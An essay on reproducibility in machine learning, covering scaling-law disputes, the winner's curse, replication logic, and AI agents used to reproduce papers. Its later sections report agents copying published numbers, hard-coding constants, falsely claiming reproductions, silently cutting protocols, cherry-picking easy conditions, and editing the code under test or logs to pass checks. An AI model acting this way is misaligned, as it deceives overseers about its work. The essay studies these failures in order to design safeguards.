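In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation $C$ between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on. They found that the best number of parameters grows as $C^a$ with $a=0.88$, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues studied the same question in 2022, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, and got $a=0.5$. With ten times as much computation, $a=0.88$ implies a model 7.6 times larger trained on 1.3 times as much text, while $a=0.5$ implies increasing both by a factor of 3.2.

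Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the exponents differed because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The learning rate should fall towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had not matched this decay to each model's training length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test this explanation. It approximated Kaplan's set-up and then made one correction after another, on two collections of text.

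| Set-up | $a$, OpenWebText2 | $a$, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup, when the learning rate rises | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching the decay to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Learning rate decay made little difference, and the last set-up reached an exponent of about 0.5 without it. Correcting the compute count made the largest difference. Kaplan's team had left out the last layer, which understated compute by roughly 10% for large models and 90% for the smallest, so the two studies were partly measuring different things. The rest of the gap came from training settings that did not suit small models. The warmup was so long that some of them reached their best training length before it ended,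 and the large batches left them with only a few hundred training steps.

On OpenWebText2, the bookkeeping correction accounts for almost half of the fall in the exponent (0.165 of 0.346). Each correction builds on the ones before it, so applying them in a different order might change their shares. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) also attribute the disagreement to how parameters were counted and to the small size of Kaplan's models.

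### A procedure

1. Compare the changed experiment with the same-conditions rerun and not with the published score.
2. Check the code and data. Count the examples, read some inputs and outputs, and compare the code with the paper. This costs little, and a bug found later would invalidate the runs made before it.
3. Undo the changes one at a time, starting from the changed experiment.
4. Vary the suspected condition in steps. A bug is unlikely to produce an effect that grows steadily with the condition.
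5. Ask a second team to repeat the decisive runs, preferably with its own code.
6. Consult the original authors, as early as there is a specific question to ask.

Undoing changes can explain a disagreement only if somebody has noticed those changes. The team that rebuilt ImageNet did not list harder images as a change, because noise in the matching had introduced them without its knowledge.

A second team is most useful when it doesn't use the first team's code. But Arvan, Doğruöz and Parde (2023) point out in *Investigating Reproducibility at Interspeech Conferences* that if the original code is unavailable, it is hard to find out why the two teams' results differ.

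### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a paper reports that adding a dictionary lookup to a text classifier raises its accuracy on news articles by 4.0 points. Another team tests the method on forum posts, using a newer base model and macro-averaged F1 instead of accuracy, and finds that the lookup lowers F1 by 1.4 points.

The lead has a standard deviation of 1.0 point across pairs of runs, so the team uses ten pairs for each measurement, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 points.

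| Experiment | Lead from the lookup (points) |
|---|---|
| Published | +4.0 |
| Same-conditions rerun | +2.4 |
| All three changes, first attempt | −1.4 |
| All three changes, after a bug fix | −0.6 |
| The same, but with accuracy | −0.4 |
| The same, but with the old base model | +0.1 |
| The same, but with news articles | +2.0 |

In the rerun, before the team changed anything, the lead was 1.6 points smaller than published. The team then read fifty forum posts as the classifier receives them and found that the new loading script cuts each post off after 128 words. Fixing the script recovers 0.8 points.

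Next the team undoes the changes. Rescoring the saved outputs with accuracy requires no new runs and recovers only 0.2 points. Going back to the old base model recovers 0.7 points, which could be chance, since the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.45. Going back to news articles recovers 2.6 points, so the forum posts are the most likely main cause.

Forum posts differ from news in many ways, but a dictionary has an obvious weakness with misspelled words. These make up 2% of the words in the news articles and 18% in the posts. The team goes back to the original set-up and misspells more and more words in the news articles:

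| Misspelled words | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead (points) | +2.4 | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

It also runs the reverse test, in which correcting the spelling in the forum posts raises the lead there from −0.6 to +1.7. Misspelling therefore explains most of the loss, though perhaps not all of it.

A third team writes its own program from the paper and gets +2.2 on news and −0.3 on forum posts, both close to the earlier results. The original authors then reply that they tried four settings of the lookup, with one pair of runs each, and published the best result. If the four settings were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.0 point better than it was. That would explain most of the 1.6-point gap between the paper and the rerun, and chance could explain the rest.

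A study that compared only the published score with the first attempt would have reported a loss of 5.4 points on forum posts. The posts account for about half of that loss. The lookup seems to add about 2.4 points on well-spelled text and nothing on text full of mistakes.

### What the original authors can add

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes attempts to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 and wrote to authors about 50 of the 255. The attempts succeeded for 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not.

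The replies can't fully explain the successful reproductions. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that authors who trust their results may be more willing to answer. Large replication projects in other fields also found no such benefit from involving the authors. Still, Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. The usual problem was a missing step, unclear notation or an unstated setting, which an author can often clarify in one email.

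Authors can also find their own errors. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their scaling law in three ways. Two implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the third implied about 70. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) repeated the third analysis on 240 data points, reconstructed from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, and also got about 20.

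The reported uncertainty also suggested a problem. The original confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take some 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably made fewer than 500. After the first version of Besiroglu and colleagues' analysis was published, a member of the original team explained that the code had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the original paper had made the fit look even worse.

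Here the error was in the original work, and correcting it strengthened the work's conclusion because all three methods then agreed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the guidance robust to several changes in the analysis.

### Why published results shrink

A measured score is a true score plus noise. Choosing the best of several measured scores favours those with lucky noise, so the winner tends to score lower when measured again, an effect called the winner's curse.

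Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its expected size. Suppose a researcher tries $K$ versions of a system, whose true effects have variance $s^2$, and measures each with independent noise of variance $e^2$. On average, the measured effect of the best-looking version exceeds its true effect by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. In the invented example, $K=4$, $e=1$ and $s=0$, which gives 1.03 points. If the settings truly differed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the excess would be 0.73, because the best-looking setting would more often really be better.

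Hu and Tang had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on separate questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. People who tune prompts on a benchmark can overestimate accuracy in the same way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that reporting the winning prompt's score can change the conclusion about whether tuning helped.

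Belz and colleagues were puzzled that even reruns under the same conditions gave worse scores more often than better ones. Selection may also explain this. If authors publish their best run, a rerun will usually score lower even if nothing has changed. Reproducers who lack some details of the original set-up would also get lower scores, so selection may not be the only cause.

Training with new seeds reveals whether a result came from a lucky run, but checking for luck in the choice of test items requires new items. A rerun that keeps the same seed and test set can reproduce a lucky result exactly.

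*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) distinguishes reproducible methods, where the same code gives the same numbers, from reproducible inferences, where a different experiment supports the same conclusion. Fixing the seed makes the methods reproducible, but the conclusion may then hold only for that seed.

In one study, researchers trained ten image classifiers ten times on each of six datasets, using a different seed each time. They then picked one run of each classifier at random, ranked the ten, and repeated this 1,000 times to see what a paper with one run per model might have reported. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ranking changed greatly from one draw to another. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs, it was much more stable. The ranking also varied widely between datasets.

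The instability on MNIST is not very surprising, since most of the classifiers misread fewer than one digit in a hundred, so their error rates differ very little. The differences between datasets matter more. A well-known 2016 paper introduced a modified ResNet, a type of deep network, and reported that it beat the ordinary one. With that paper's settings, it did so on CIFAR-10. When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned each network separately, the modified version still tended to do better across all six datasets, but the ordinary one sometimes won on CIFAR-10.

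This doesn't refute the 2016 paper, which used much deeper networks. Bouthillier and colleagues kept the same split between training and test data and searched for good settings only once per network and dataset, so they probably understate how much rankings can change.

### Blaming the change

The main objection to changing conditions on purpose is that it protects the original claim, because people can count a success as support and blame a failure on unsuitable new data or an unsuitable new model. Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, make this objection to "conceptual replications" in psychology, which test an old idea with new methods. Researchers seldom publish the failures, so the literature can seem to confirm an effect that does not exist. For example, if twenty teams each test a useless method in a different new setting at the 5% significance level,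 on average one will find a gain. If only that team publishes, the method appears to generalise.

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) redefines a replication as a study for which "any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence" about the earlier claim. Success must raise confidence in the claim and failure must lower it, and researchers should commit to this beforehand where they can. If a failure would leave their confidence unchanged, the study only tests how far the claim generalises. By this definition, running ULMFiT's English model on Korean reviews was hardly a replication, since few people would have doubted the method after a failure.

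Nosek and Errington say that in many conceptual replications, a success would support the claim but a failure would not count against it. That is impossible for anyone who reasons consistently with probabilities. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a method passes a severe test 40% of the time if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. A success then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 89%, and a failure lowers it to 39%. The failure changes the probability less, but it must lower it, because the probabilities after success and failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original 50%. Ten independent failures would lower the probability to about 1%. Treating every failure as uninformative is therefore a mistake, however severe the test.

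The definition makes it harder to excuse a failed replication afterwards, because a researcher who has written down that a failure on forum posts would count against the claim can't easily dismiss that failure. *The best time to argue about what a replication means?* (2020), a comment in *Nature*, recommends that the original researchers also agree to the design and the expectations in advance.

A team can commit to taking a result seriously and still not publish a failed replication. The commitment also doesn't settle what a failure means. As Nosek and Errington acknowledge, the original result may have been a false positive, the new study may have missed a real effect, or the claim may have a limit that nobody knew about.

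Sometimes a change in conditions does explain why a result fails to repeat. Otto Loewi showed with frogs that a nerve acts on the heart by releasing a chemical, but he and others later failed to repeat the result. He had used winter frogs, whose hearts respond much more strongly to the chemical than those of summer frogs. The season was a legitimate explanation because it led to a prediction that further experiments confirmed. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests a similar standard for authors whose finding fails to replicate. They can concede, show that the finding holds under conditions they specify, or at least state the exact conditions under which they expect it to hold.

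When results disagree, machine learning researchers can test an explanation more easily than psychologists can, because undoing a change often takes only computing time. Someone who blames misspellings in forum posts can correct them and see whether the model regains its lead. I therefore consider an untested explanation a weak defence, at least when the test is easy to run. It is a stronger defence when the original model is no longer available or a single training run costs millions.

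### When the results agree

Agreement needs an explanation too, because two studies can share a flaw. An almost perfect reproduction on the argument-comprehension data still had the wording cues in its data, and a second team that used the same set-up also found that Qwen improved under random rewards. Researchers can expose such flaws with a run that ought to fail, such as one that hides the question or randomises the reward.

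A method of analysis can be tested on artificial data with a known answer. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the most popular way of estimating scaling laws. In that method, researchers train models of different sizes at several fixed computing budgets, fit a parabola to the losses at each budget, and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not quite a parabola, so this estimate can be wrong even when the data contain no noise. The error can grow if the model sizes are not centred on the best one.

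Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models and reported that the best amount of training text grows as $C^{0.537}$. Czech and colleagues read the data points off Meta's published figure, applied the same method and got 0.5368, a successful reproduction. But when they fitted the full formula for the loss to the same points, they found that the parabola method recommends about 60% more text than the full formula at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model. They estimate that the extra text would waste 6.5% of the computing budget, or about $1.4 million, with a range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

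The 60% figure is a comparison between two estimates, since nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3. The parabola method is probably the source of the error, because the two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed the badly centred and nearly flat sets of runs. DeepMind, DeepSeek and Microsoft have also used the parabola method, so similar results from these companies are not fully independent evidence. Porian and colleagues interpolated between their data points instead of fitting a parabola, so this bias should not affect their exponent of about 0.5.

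## Using AI agents to run the study

Undoing changes one at a time, adding seeds and trying more models all take runs that a small team may not have time for. AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the output, can do much of this work with little of the team's time. For a 19-day challenge in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Automatic judging confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and found at least one falsified or disputed claim in 23%. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

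*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers checked every claimed falsification a second time. This makes the reported failures more trustworthy than the reported successes, which an agent can get wrong just as easily. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face promised that its team would read the logbooks before confirming any prizes. The team could do this for a few winners, but hardly for thousands of logbooks.

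Checking agents' work is becoming the largest part of the job. The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested cost $12.21 per run on average, so running ten models on ten datasets would cost about $1,200 at that rate. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each research project, which would be 220 hours for a hundred projects. Runs that share code take less time to check, but checking them probably still takes longer than launching them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on optimisation theory and physical science, and estimate that they would need months to review a few weeks of output.

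### MechEvalAgent

Bai and colleagues tried to automate the checking too. Their system, MechEvalAgent, examines finished studies in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain which parts of a network produce a behaviour. It runs on the coding agent Claude Code and needs the study's plan, code, data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. Separate agents then carry out these steps:

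1. Compare the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another.
2. Run each block of code and check that it computes what the documentation describes.
3. Repeat the study in a fresh session, with the plan and code but without the report.
4. Compare the new results with the report. The numbers must lie within 5% of the originals, the conclusions must agree, and the new write-up must not use information from outside the study's files.
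5. Look for a new model, new data or, for a proposed method, a similar task on which the result also holds. The agent has up to three trials, and one working example is enough to pass.

Step 3 withholds the report because an agent that has seen the results might copy them or work backwards from them. Withholding it doesn't remove what the model remembers from training, so step 4 looks for outside information.

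Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, an agent had repeated the work in a well-known paper, in another ten an agent had worked on an open question, and the last ten were by human researchers. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults that human experts had found, and 51 that they had missed. The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could only read the files.

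The 51 extra faults are probably an overcount, because the system checked each project three times and one failing verdict was enough to record a fault. Requiring two failing verdicts raised agreement with the experts to 89%. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and one expert assessed each project.

Step 5 matters most for a reproduction under varied conditions, and it is the weakest. Every agent-produced project passed it. If a finding holds on only 30% of models and each trial picks a model at random, a check that needs just one success in three trials passes 66% of the time. Requiring a pass in all three checks would cut this to 28% if the checks were independent, but an agent looking for a suitable model may well choose the same familiar one each time. Some projects also passed on a loose resemblance, such as early layers doing a similar job in another model, which the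 experts considered insufficient. Reporting the number of successes and trials, such as one in three, would be more informative.

### RECLAIM

RECLAIM tests whether agents can reproduce results from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, another large conference. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result before any agent started, usually the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim. They also set a computing budget of up to 96 hours on an H100, a fast Nvidia chip. The papers fall into three groups:

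- Run: the original authors released code, data and trained weights.
- Retrain: the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model.
- Reimplement: the code is missing, so the agent has to write it.

The agent gets the paper, any released files and the target number. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run from its logs and outputs. It treats the agent's final report as unverified and traces each number to the command that produced it. Scores go from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as reproduced. A serious breach of integrity, such as copying a number from the paper, writing a constant into the code, or reporting a different quantity in place of the target, sets the score to 0. The auditor gave 55 runs a zero for such breaches, about one graded run in seven.

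| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All (100) | Share of computing budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10% |

The agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. Human graders who had not seen the auditor's scores mostly agreed with them (F1 of 0.82). F1 combines precision and recall, so if both were 0.82, about 13 of the 73 would be wrong. Each agent tried each paper once, and the gap between DeepSeek and Muse Spark could easily be due to chance.

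Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so lack of computing time was not the problem. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its results fell outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand, so some of these 76 failures may be due to problems in the papers.

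These rates are a poor guide to the strongest models because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to limit costs. They also report that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work.

RECLAIM also mostly tests whether agents can reproduce reported values. For 62 of the 100 papers, the target is a single number, and the agent passes if its result is within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% if the paper states none. One target is an accuracy of 79.42% for a method that the paper presents as an improvement on earlier ones. Under the 5% rule, an agent could pass with 76% without running any of the earlier methods. Another target is an average precision of 98.89, so 94 would pass, although it is more than five times as far from a perfect score.

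In social science, agents have reproduced studies' conclusions much more often than their effect sizes. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and main claim from each of 180 published studies. It produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%.

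### When the task goes beyond copying a result

The RExBench benchmark (2025) comes closer to a reproduction under varied conditions. In each of its twelve tasks, an agent gets a published paper, its code and an expert's instructions for an extension that nobody has implemented. A program then runs the agent's code to check whether it meets the success criteria. None of the nine agents completed most of the tasks, and the best completed fewer than 40% even with extra hints. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. It still makes sense for the expert to choose the change and the agent to carry it out. ARE-bench (2026) draws on researchers' real working sessions, and its tasks include setting up experiments across several models.

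Agents do much worse when they have to choose the experiments themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credit for each. Its agents handled the engineering, from debugging rented machines to running hundreds of experiments, but the papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

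One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built on. The agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage for this task. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper generalised from a few failures, which is as unsound as generalising from a few successes.

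In a repeat on this question, GPT-5.6 Sol found a better dataset but again ran experiments that were too small. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers had their own answers and knew that an AI had written the results. Still, the evidence favours leaving the choice of conditions to people, at least with these models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

### How agent runs go wrong

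An agent may pick conditions on which the result is likely to hold. In Kirgis and colleagues' other project, on the personas that language models adopt, the agent tested hand-picked style traits. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, called them "the friendliest possible case". This problem shows up in the files as planned conditions with no results, or as small, convenient datasets that were not in the plan.

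In nine RECLAIM runs, all on papers with released code, the main failure was that the agent copied the number reported in the paper. The clearest sign of copying is that no command in the log produces the number, and another is a match that is too exact. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, two independent runs will agree to one decimal place only about 3% of the time.

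An agent can also fail more subtly, by drifting towards the expected answer. For 82 of the studies that Holtdirk and colleagues examined, human analysts had also reanalysed the data. Claude agreed with the published conclusion in 95% of these studies, and the human analysts agreed in 83%. The difference doesn't show that Claude is the better analyst, because the humans could choose their own methods while Claude was instructed to test the published claim. Hiding the methods section, or everything except the abstract, hardly changed how often Claude recovered the effect size. The data and the claim may be enough to suggest the analysis, or Claude may have memorised some of the studies.

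Agents also simplify the protocol without saying so. In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the fresh session got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples, although the instructions called for the full dataset. The human expert missed this, but counting the examples in the output files would have caught it.

Agents sometimes change a study's conditions while trying to be helpful. *AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) has agents fill gaps in a paper by reading up to three closely related papers and their code. This is a reasonable way to guess a missing setting, but the guess should be listed as a change. Released files can also be misleading. In 38 RECLAIM runs, the agent measured the wrong released file, such as the wrong model, and for seven papers the release gave a setting that differed from the paper's.

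Finally, an agent may report success when the work is unfinished or wrong. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and the auditor confirmed only 10, so at least 33 of the claims were false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27, so discounting all self-reports by the same amount would not work. An unfinished run usually leaves traces, such as a log that stops before the final evaluation, missing output files or a mostly unused budget. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents working under a main agent misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

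### Safeguards

People should choose the models, datasets and seeds before the agent starts, and give every combination its own row in a results file. The agent then has to enter a number, an error or "not run" in each row, so that no condition goes missing unnoticed. If the agent substitutes a different model or dataset, that combination gets a new row. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium after another model failed to load. The human expert criticised the choice as unjustified, and the reason for it appeared only in the code.

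The agent that runs the experiment should get the method without the results, and a separate program should compare its results with the published ones. Papers mix methods and results, so someone has to remove the result tables and any results reported in the abstract and text. This protects less well against copying when the paper is famous, because the model may remember its results.

Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. In RECLAIM, the software that ran the agents recorded their commands in a folder the agents could edit, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no check for such edits. The files under test need the same protection. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the code it was checking so it could justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

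People should also read a random sample of the runs, including ones that gave the expected result. If they read only the surprising ones, they will correct false failures but miss false successes.

A researcher can test the whole set-up by including a condition where the result is known not to hold and checking whether the agent reports the failure. For the method that matches words across languages, English–German with fastText vectors would be a good test, since every run failed there. An agent that reports the 48% accuracy obtained with word2vec vectors has used the wrong vectors or copied the old number. If the agent must see the paper, the researcher can instead change the published score in the agent's copy. A genuine run should then produce a different score from the altered one.

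Several planted failures are better than one, and they should look like ordinary conditions. Even if the agent correctly reports all ten planted failures, the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is still 26%, by the formula used earlier for datasets, so people still have to read some of the ordinary runs.
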